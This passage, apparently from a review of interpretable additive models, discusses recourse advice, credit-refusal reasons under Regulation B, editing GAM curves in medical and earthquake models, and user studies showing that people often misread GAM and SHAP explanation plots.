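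In this model, each extra $1,000 of yearly income adds 0.1 to the score and each extra $1,000 of savings adds 0.2. If only income changed, it would have to rise by $6,000 to close the gap of 0.6. But suppose the applicant would save half of any extra income over the next year. Each extra $1,000 of income then adds 0.1 directly and 0.1 through savings, so $3,000 is enough. A tool such as GAM Coach, which searches over edits to the input, would recommend twice the necessary rise in income. An intervention can also have side effects that lower the score. If the model had a term for length of residence, moving to another town for a better-paid job would lower the score on that term.

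"Recourse" means the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that these steps should be interventions in a causal model instead of edits to an input. A search over interventions accounts for each action's downstream effects and looks for the action that takes the least effort, which may be on a feature with a short contribution bar. The search requires a causal graph of how the features influence one another, and any mistakes in the graph carry over to the result.

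An applicant can also win approval without becoming a safer borrower. If the age of an applicant's car predicts repayment because wealthier people tend to drive newer cars, replacing the car raises the score but does not make the applicant wealthier. Borrowing money to buy the new car could make repayment harder. Advice that helps both the applicant and the lender has to concern features that influence repayment.

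Even a correct estimate of an effect is usually an average. In the hospital example, intensive care prevents 14 deaths among every 100 patients with the condition, but the figures do not show which 14. In the credit example, the applicant may save less of the extra income than other people do. Whether a particular person would have had a different outcome is what Pearl calls a counterfactual question, and answering it requires stronger assumptions than estimating the average effect of an intervention. Zapata Gonzalez leaves such questions to future work.

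### Reasons for refusing credit

The explanation that American law requires for a credit refusal is more like a bar chart of contributions than advice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that it is not enough to tell applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

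The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons in a scoring system, and also allows others that give substantially similar results. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Alternatively, it can use the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. If the lender centres an additive model on all its applicants, the most negative contributions are exactly the reasons that the comparison with all applicants would select. The comparison with narrowly approved applicants changes the reference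 point and can change the order:

| Factor | Applicant's contribution | Average contribution of narrowly approved applicants | Shortfall from all applicants | Shortfall from narrowly approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Savings | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Income | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Credit history is the main reason for the refusal by one method, and savings by the other. Narrowly approved applicants also tend to have short credit histories, so credit history does little to distinguish them from the refused applicant. Both lists of reasons correctly describe the same model and decision.

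Regulation B changed in 2026, but the amendments listed in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern other subjects. They end liability under the regulation for practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives 21 July 2026 as their effective date.

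A list of reasons lets an applicant check the facts behind a refusal and dispute an error, such as a savings account missing from the record. It doesn't identify the best things to change. In this example, neither method ranks income first, even though another $3,000 of income would have been enough for approval.

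## Should a curve that looks wrong be edited?

A hospital can't safely use a model to decide whom to send home if asthma lowers the model's predicted risk of death. If the model is additive, the hospital can change the asthma term and leave the other terms alone. In an EBM, this means overwriting a few numbers in a lookup table. The change requires no retraining, and a reviewer can see exactly what it was. Showing that the new numbers are better than the old ones is harder.

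### The editing tools

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program for editing additive models with a mouse. The user selects part of a response curve and chooses a tool. The table shows what the main tools do to an invented section of curve with four bins, each containing the same number of cases.

| Tool | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
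|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original heights | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Flatten to the left bin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interpolate | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Force to rise | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interpolation keeps the two ends and draws a straight line between them. The tool that forces a curve to rise uses isotonic regression, which finds heights that never fall while changing the originals as little as possible, giving more weight to bins with more cases. Here it sets both out-of-order bins to their average of 0.40. If bin 2 had three times as many cases as bin 3, it would set both to 0.45.

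After each edit, the program recomputes the model's accuracy for all cases, the selected cases or a group such as women. It also lists the features on which the selected cases differ most from the rest, and keeps a log so users can explain or undo their edits.

### Three edits to the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues tried the program on the pneumonia data. One researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. Their model had an AUC of 0.853 before editing.

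The age curve of a model that predicts patient deaths drops sharply above 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The editors raised this part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients because they had no solid evidence that people over 100 are at lower risk. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, a disproportionate number of them women. After the edit, the model wrongly predicted death for two more of the 28, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

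The second edit concerned the jump in the late eighties. Wang and colleagues state that the predicted likelihood of dying increases by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. They don't give the heights of the curve, but the figure is probably in percentage points, since heights of 0.2 and 0.4 in log-odds would convert to probabilities of 54.98% and 59.87%, exactly 4.89 points apart. That calculation assumes a patient whose intercept and other terms add up to zero. For a patient at the dataset's average risk of 10.9%, the same step would add only about 2 points. The editors worried that patients aged 81 to 86 might miss necessary care, so they interpolated the curve from 81 to 87. Caruana and colleagues had suggested checking whether the jump reappears in another sample, but the editors report no such check.

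Finally, they removed the effect of asthma. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes the same edit in an earlier, hypothetical scenario, where a doctor deletes the bar for asthmatics, changing their contribution from −0.2 to 0. In a centred term, the bar for everyone else lies slightly above zero, so the model still treats asthma as very slightly protective unless the doctor deletes that bar too.

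The drop of 0.0004 is the only change in accuracy that either paper reports for these edits. The 2022 paper says the 5,000 patients came from the training data, where almost any change to a fitted model lowers its accuracy somewhat. The earlier paper says the edit for patients over 100 should improve predictions for new patients, but does not test this. Also, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the cutoff between yes and no, so an edit could raise many patients' predicted risk from 8% to 10% without affecting it.

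### What users made of it

Seven data scientists who had built GAMs at work tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. They had volunteered through the InterpretML project's online forum. On a scale of 1 to 7, their average ratings were 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. Their favourite tools were deletion and forcing a curve to rise or fall. The study did not measure whether their edits made the model better.

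Most of them already changed models that had learned odd patterns, usually by removing features or retraining. Two needed sensible curves to explain refusals to loan applicants. One had found that smoothing small bumps and forcing curves to only rise or only fall improved accuracy in deployment.

The seven participants disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, an applicant's score rises as debt grows from 0% to 3% of income, and falls only when debt exceeds 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of these five raised the scores for low debt anyway, one because a model should not "punish people with no debt". Another left the rise in place, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant considered it more objective to retrain until the model learned the expected trend. Another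 worried that an editor could add "whatever relationship they want".

### What an edit assumes

The strongest reason to edit a curve is to remove a known danger before researchers have worked out its cause. A physician on the GAM Changer team edited a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 patients. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether a fever drug works before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip because it might make these children look healthier than they were. The physician also removed many small dips between 104 and 105.5 °F, saying it would be a catastrophe if a child whose temperature fell within one of them died.

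Some of the sepsis edits also reflected a preference for false alarms over missed cases. The physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors, and left a suspicious jump at very high pressure alone because it erred on the side of treatment. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger. But a general preference for false alarms doesn't require changing any curve. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues edited an EBM for detecting signs of severe weather in satellite images. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), they point out that raising the intercept has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a positive prediction.

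Editing the asthma term also requires guessing that better care explains the low death rate, and guessing the right replacement value. In the invented hospital with intensive care, the condition's step was −0.32 under present care and +0.81 without intensive care. Setting it to zero is wrong for both cases. It moves the model towards +0.81, the figure needed for deciding who can do without intensive care, but covers less than a third of the distance. Wang and colleagues call their asthma edit conservative and say that further experiments should show whether it goes far enough.

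Test accuracy can't determine whether a curve should be edited. If asthmatics in the records really did die less often, removing that pattern from the model will make its predictions less accurate on new records from the same hospital. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that the patterns that make the model unsafe for treatment decisions also improve its score on the test set.

### Setting a term to zero or refitting without the feature

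Removing the asthma column and training again may look like a cleaner solution than editing. It can put the pattern back into the model through another feature. Suppose that a numerical risk score follows the formula

score = −0.3 × asthma − 0.1 × inhaler

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Of the patients who own an inhaler, 80% have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. A regression without the asthma column can only learn the average score of each inhaler group, which is −0.1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.34 for owners and −0.05 × 0.3 = −0.015 for the rest.

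| Patient | Original model | Asthma term set to zero | Refitted without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and inhaler | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| Asthma only | −0.30 | 0 | −0.015 |
| Inhaler only | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

After refitting without the asthma feature, the model still gives most asthmatics who own an inhaler nearly as low a risk score as before, and it now gives inhaler owners without asthma the same low score. The plots no longer include an asthma curve where someone could notice the problem. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) explains that learning algorithms extract as much signal as they can from the available features, and so indirectly model the missing ones. Caruana advises keeping a suspect feature in the model during training, letting its term become as biased as it can, and only then deleting or editing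 that term.

This works less well when the features already share the effect. An EBM might have assigned part of asthma's −0.3 to the inhaler feature from the start, and deleting the asthma term would not remove that part. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, fitting the one-feature curves first tended to credit variables that were not in the true formula but were correlated with variables that were.

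Correlated terms can also cancel each other. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) constructs two closely related features that carry opposite signals. The EBM gives them curves that are nearly mirror images, so together they add almost nothing to any prediction. Deleting the curve that looks wrong would leave the other without its offset and could shift predictions that had been accurate. Before saving an edit, it is worth checking the terms of correlated features and any heat maps that contain the edited feature.

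Caruana and colleagues list two other ways the 1990s project could have repaired its neural networks. It could have retrained them without asthmatics. In the inhaler example, this would recover the inhaler's own effect of −0.1, but the model would learn nothing about asthma. The project could also have relabeled all asthmatics as deaths, which Caruana and colleagues admit would confuse care with death.

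### Recording or predicting the treatment

If care explains the asthma pattern, a more direct remedy is to add data about that care to the model's inputs. Weld suggests adding a feature for whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient, and expects that the retrained model would then show asthma itself as a danger, but he doesn't test this. The remedy also requires a record of the relevant care, much of which hasn't happened yet when a patient arrives.

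Loreaux, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, predict the treatment instead. They trained a neural network on 14,895 intensive-care stays and held back another 3,440 for validation and testing. The network uses data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict death in intensive care and 13 treatments, such as ventilation, blood transfusion and drugs that raise blood pressure. The risk score is unchanged, but the doctor also sees the predicted treatments.

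Two patients in the study were men in their early eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery, both with risk scores in the lowest tenth. For one, the network mainly predicted treatment with drugs that remove excess fluid. For the other, it predicted a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to support his blood pressure, and his stay was indeed more complicated. A doctor who saw only the two low scores might have concluded that both men needed little care.

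The network's AUC for death was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a logistic regression based on a standard severity score. Its AUC for treatments ranged from 0.63 for ventilation to 0.96 for muscle-paralysing drugs. Loreaux and colleagues don't compare the network with one trained to predict death alone, so it is unclear whether adding treatments made its predictions of death better or worse. They also had not yet tested the display with clinicians. A hospital could apply the same approach without a neural network by training one additive model for death and another for each treatment. But the approach only shows which treatments the risk score already reflects, and doesn't estimate what would happen to the patient without them.

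### Constraining curves during fitting

In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) prefer to build expert knowledge into training. Their method makes each curve from cubic polynomial pieces and restricts every boosting update so that a curve required to fall can never rise. They argue that this finds the best model that obeys the rule, whereas editing a finished curve can reduce predictive power.

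Salvadé and Hillel tested the constraints on data about 81,086 trips in London, where the model predicts whether a person walks, cycles, drives or takes public transport. The constraints require each option to become less attractive as its cost, travel time, transfers or congestion increase. They also require most of the response curves to flatten out, on the assumption that an extra minute matters more on a ten-minute trip than on a three-hour one. The data contradicted this assumption for bus and rail times, so Salvadé and Hillel reversed it for those two curves.

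| Constraints, each added to the previous ones | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6734 |
| Smooth curves | 0.6749 |
| Each feature affects only its own means of transport | 0.6744 |
| Curves may only fall | 0.6792 |
| Curves must bend in the chosen direction | 0.6757 |

All the constraints together raised the loss by 0.3%. Logistic regression had a loss of 0.731 on the same data, so the constraints reduced the flexible model's advantage over it by about 4%. They also removed the parts of the cycling curve that had made longer rides look more attractive. These results come from one dataset, and Salvadé and Hillel did not compare their method with editing a finished model.

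Such constraints work well for bumps caused by noise, because the other curves can readjust to the corrected one. In the asthma case, this readjustment is a problem. If a constraint kept the asthma term in the inhaler example from going below zero, the best fit would have an asthma term of zero and an inhaler term of −0.34, as in the model without an asthma column.

### Correcting an earthquake model

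Hsiao and colleagues edited their finished Christchurch model, in which shallow groundwater and very strong shaking seemed to protect the ground. They changed the terms for groundwater depth, shaking strength and distance to the nearest river because these terms had a large influence and the physically expected direction of each effect is clear. They left slope unchanged because it was a weak predictor, and elevation because it has no clear physical meaning in this context.

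For groundwater and shaking, they replaced each curve with a smooth S-shaped one fitted to the parts they trusted. The S-shape fitted the river curve badly, so they drew a single step by hand. For each pair of edited features, they added the two new curves, rescaled the sum to the range of the old heat map and copied it into the cells where it differed from the old map by more than 40% of that range. This replaced about 12% of the cells in the map for groundwater and shaking.

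| Test result | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

AUC fell by more than the 4–5% performance loss that Hsiao and colleagues describe as acceptable. Part of the fall may come from how they rebuilt the heat maps. They replaced cells with the sum of two single-feature curves, which purification would remove from a pair term, so the model counts the same effects twice in those cells. At one site close to the river, the contribution of the pair term for river distance and shaking went from −3.7 to +3.2. This edit turned the model's correct prediction that the ground there would not spread into an incorrect one.

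Hsiao and colleagues defend the edited model's reasoning at this site as physically sound. They suspect that the original model predicted correctly for the wrong reason, because neither version has data on soil type. If soil did protect such sites, adding soil type as a feature would address the cause, whereas the edit removes the model's only way of accounting for soil in Christchurch. The edited model might still do better in a city where shallow groundwater doesn't coincide with resistant soil, but testing that would require data from another earthquake, and the study tested both models only on Christchurch.

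## Do people read these displays correctly?

Specialists in additive models found the dip in the lung-function curve and the gap in the heart-rate curve. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary data scientists would notice faults like these.

### Faults planted in the data

The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work and then built those problems into a test. They used census records from 1994 and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists each received the altered data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one randomly chosen kind of display. Six saw InterpretML's plots of a GAM. Five saw SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with almost the same accuracy. Both kinds of display included an importance ranking, curves for single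 features and charts for single predictions. The researchers then asked about each problem:

| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in wrongly | Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed as different employers | 1 of 11 |
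| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would still work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests, but they did well only on the last two problems, which a data scientist could recognize from general experience without reading a plot closely. On the other four problems, the eleven participants earned credit in 11 of 44 cases. They rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7.

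The wrong ages produced a spike at 38 in the age curve. One GAM user read the curve correctly but did not ask what had caused the spike, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user checked the age pattern with a separate statistical test on the same faulty data, got the same result and reported complete confidence.

Two participants instead relied on the displays less, because the displays explained less than they had expected. One of them complained that the plots had different axis ranges. Many other participants missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

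### What does the score mean?

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants saw ready-made plots and could not explore the data themselves. About half saw the real plots. The rest saw rankings and single-prediction charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important.

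People with GAM plots answered more of the four reading questions correctly than people with SHAP plots. They were also more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. The researchers made about 40 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few could look significant by chance, but these three differences appeared with both the real and the rearranged plots. The two packages draw their charts differently, and a SHAP user in the earlier test had asked whether reading one of its charts required calipers, so the result may be due more to the charts than to additive models.

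People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using GAM plots. But they were not significantly more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants rated its readiness for deployment above neutral. Many relied on intuition from earlier projects.

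The survey also asked participants to describe the axes. Every plot had one axis that showed a score, and few participants could say what the score meant. The table combines the answers for both tools.

| Description of the score axis | Chart for one prediction | Curve for one feature | Importance ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
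| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. In the invented hospital model, such a reader would see +1.1 for prior admissions and think it was the patient's predicted risk. Some people who only repeated the title may have understood more than they wrote, since the survey took about 44 minutes and asked for many written answers.

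These results raise doubts about the common assumption in design work that people without technical knowledge can understand these displays. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) list twelve ways of explaining a prediction that they consider understandable without such knowledge, including feature contributions and response curves. They then showed 32 laypeople example cards of each and asked them to choose and sort the cards for four tasks. This is a good way to learn what people want from an explanation, but it doesn't show whether they read it correctly.

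In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots somewhat more accurately. More experienced people were also less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the links between experience and confidence strong, but the correlations are only −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model. Exceptions included someone with two months of experience who was worried by the spike in the age curve, and someone with four years who saw no "red flags" in the plots with rearranged names.

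### Doctors reading risk curves

Doctors did better on a more direct test of reading. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and showed eight of its plots, four curves and four heat maps, to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The researchers chose half of the plots for agreeing with medical knowledge and half for contradicting it. Each doctor first watched a ten-minute video that explained the model and worked through examples.

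The doctors then judged yes-or-no statements about each plot, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% of the 360 answers right. Guessing would give 50%, so people who knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 83%. The doctors typically rated their own understanding as "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

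The doctors agreed less when the researchers asked which plots should stay in the model. They disagreed about which ones contradicted medical knowledge, much as the users of GAM Changer had disagreed about what to edit. The doctors' comments and answers also showed that plots are harder to read when they have bins of different widths, complicated shapes, weak effects or extreme values.

The vertical axis was also easy to misread because it used base-10 logarithms. A height of −0.154 on this scale means 30% lower odds, but a reader who assumed the more common natural logarithm would calculate 14%. The statements about breathing rate concerned only which values carry more or less risk, so they would not have revealed this mistake.

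The doctors' high score is compatible with the data scientists' poor results because the two groups did different tasks. The doctors knew from each statement what to look for in a plot of a familiar measurement. The data scientists had to explain what the axis measured or notice a fault that nobody had pointed out.

### Does having a display lead to better answers?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a group without a display, which none of these tests had. They gave 119 people who work with machine learning the same income data, again with wrong ages and two education columns. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature to remove from the model or which ages go with a high income.

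The comparison group had a boosted-tree model without ready-made explanations and had to find or write code to examine it, with optional hints about useful functions. Two groups had ordinary GAM or SHAP plots, and two had interactive tools based on the same kinds of models.

| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
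| No ready-made display | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM plots | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People with GAM plots took a fifth of the time and scored 15 percentage points lower than the group without a display. Their score was also close to the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

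The researchers wrote two of the wrong options to be tempting, one by matching something obvious in the plot and the other by matching common beliefs about income. The published totals imply that the GAM group gave 53 correct answers, 55 tempting wrong ones and only 12 plainly wrong ones, so its members were not guessing.

One question showed the contributions for one person and asked what the model had predicted. The positive contributions outweighed the negative ones, so the correct answer was an income above $50,000. A tempting wrong option said the income was lower because the intercept was strongly negative. Anyone who chose it had looked at one prominent bar instead of adding up all the bars.

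Kaur and colleagues explain the results by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear plot makes such an answer easy to find. The group without a display read more documentation and wrote more code, which may have kept them thinking longer.

In the experiment, people who were given a display stopped sooner and made more mistakes. This doesn't show that people are better off without plots, because the comparison group could make their own and one of the hints contained a chart. Participants received a $25 gift card whatever their score, and the researchers acknowledge that a different task or a reward for accuracy might change the outcome.

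Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to get fewer right (−0.25). The survey asked people to read facts off a plot, while the experiment asked them to draw conclusions about the data and the model. Part of the negative correlation may also come from the group without a display, which was more accurate and less confident.

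*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a larger experiment with 796 people with no special training, recruited online. In each of ten rounds, participants saw bar charts for two models that predict the price of an Airbnb listing and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. Some charts came from ridge or lasso regression, which are linear models, the simplest kind of additive glass-box model. Others showed SHAP values, and a "placebo" group saw bars of random length.

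| Source of the bars | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 8 more features added | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, people who saw the real contributions of a linear model did no better than people who saw random bars. The random-bar group probably reached 60.2% by using another part of the screen, which showed each model's error for that listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error, which the instructions warned against, would have been right in five of ten rounds with the smaller feature set and six of ten with the larger one.

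SHAP charts did help with the larger set of features. The task is also an unusual use for these charts, because a bar shows how a model reached a prediction, not whether the prediction is accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using contributions to choose between models than against using them to understand a single model.

### Do readers see causes?

A reader can understand the score and still mistake a contribution for the effect of an intervention. One data scientist's comment in the 2020 survey suggests that this happens. Looking at SHAP plots, the participant approved of a model that gave widowed people a higher chance of a good income "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The plots contained no information about inheritance, so the participant supplied a cause and then treated it as a reason to trust the model. But this is one comment, and the survey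 did not measure beliefs about causes.

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) measured how people read a similar kind of explanation. Participants read counterfactual explanations instead of curves or bar charts. These are sentences that state how a different input would have changed the prediction.

In the first experiment, 93 people advised an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, some of which plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from a higher salary, such as a penthouse apartment, or have little to do with salary, such as an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read an explanation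 for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The explanations raised the recommendations significantly compared with both other groups. Compared with the group that saw only the prediction, they did not significantly change how well people expected the factors to predict salary. The explanations had no significant effect for having a degree or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already thought these affected pay.

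The second experiment, with 271 people, tested a correction by showing half of them a note that correlation is not causation. Where it applied, the note also included a statement that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations describe those correlations. These participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions.

Without the note, the explanations raised the recommendations as before. With the note, people who read the explanations gave significantly lower recommendations, about the same as those from people who saw only the prediction. This time the prediction alone also raised the recommendations slightly compared with no AI, and the note did not significantly change that effect.

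Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as relatively small. Recommendations are also only an indirect measure of belief, since someone might suggest an office plant just because it is harmless and the system seems to favour it. And a sentence beginning "If Tom had" prompts the reader to imagine changing something, while with a curve readers have to imagine the change themselves. These experiments don't show whether a curve would therefore mislead people less, or would mislead them more by showing many possible changes at once.

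*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Its 127 participants practised predicting whether an app would judge someone to be over the alcohol limit for driving. After each answer, some read that the person would have been under the limit with three drinks instead of five. Others read that the person was over the limit because of the five drinks, and a third group learned only the result. Everyone then made predictions for new people without explanations.

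Counterfactual explanations helped people predict more accurately than the bare result did, but no more accurately than causal explanations did. People still trusted the counterfactual explanations more and found them more satisfying, so an explanation people prefer need not teach them more. The study doesn't test for false causal beliefs, because the features in this task did determine the answer through a known formula. Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. If this carries over to additive models, a term with two values may be easier to understand than a long curve, but the study did not test that.

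### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The note about correlation is the only remedy in these studies that helped in a controlled comparison with people who did not receive it. Participants read it just before answering. The experiment did not test whether they would remember it a week later or apply it to a response curve, so a similar warning beside a plot is a reasonable precaution, but its effect is uncertain.

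*Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive display for a GAM of house prices. Users can compare two houses, change a feature and see where each house lies on a response curve. In one example, two houses have similar predicted prices, $190,606 and $188,620, but the rating for overall quality adds $22,295 to one and subtracts $14,340 from the other. According to the team's conference slides, twelve data scientists answered questions about the model while thinking aloud, in sessions of about an hour and a half. The participants relied on the interactive features to explore and compare predictions, and could not imagine the display without them. They were also eager to find reasons for whatever it showed, which the researchers considered a problem if people lacked healthy scepticism.

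That study explored how people use an interactive display but did not compare it with a static one. The 2024 experiment made that comparison and found no improvement in accuracy. People with interactive tools reported more effort and used more hints than people with static plots, and some described the tools as stressful or burdensome. Both tools were general-purpose and had many controls, so a simpler one might do better, but interactivity alone has not been shown to prevent misreading.

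The evidence for training is harder to judge. All the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study watched the video, so we don't know how they would have done without it. Experience with machine learning is not a reliable substitute. In the 2024 experiment, people who had spent more time with machine learning tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked obvious in the plot, but just as likely to choose a merely plausible one.

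Another proposal, from Kaur and colleagues, is to make readers work a little harder by drawing attention to uncertainty or combining plots with tasks such as writing code. They did not test any of these designs. The group without a display did well, which fits the idea, but that group differed from the others in several ways. Practitioners also did more checking when Okeson and colleagues gave them extra importance rankings, but there was no comparison group.

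Another proposal is a reporting checklist, which for additive models could require authors to state the units of the score, the population used for centring, the number of cases in each bin and whether they had purified the pair terms. This would give careful readers what they need to interpret a plot, but none of these experiments tested whether it would improve anyone's conclusions. In the 2020 study, most of the data scientists found the numbers confusing even though they had a printed tutorial that explained the scores.
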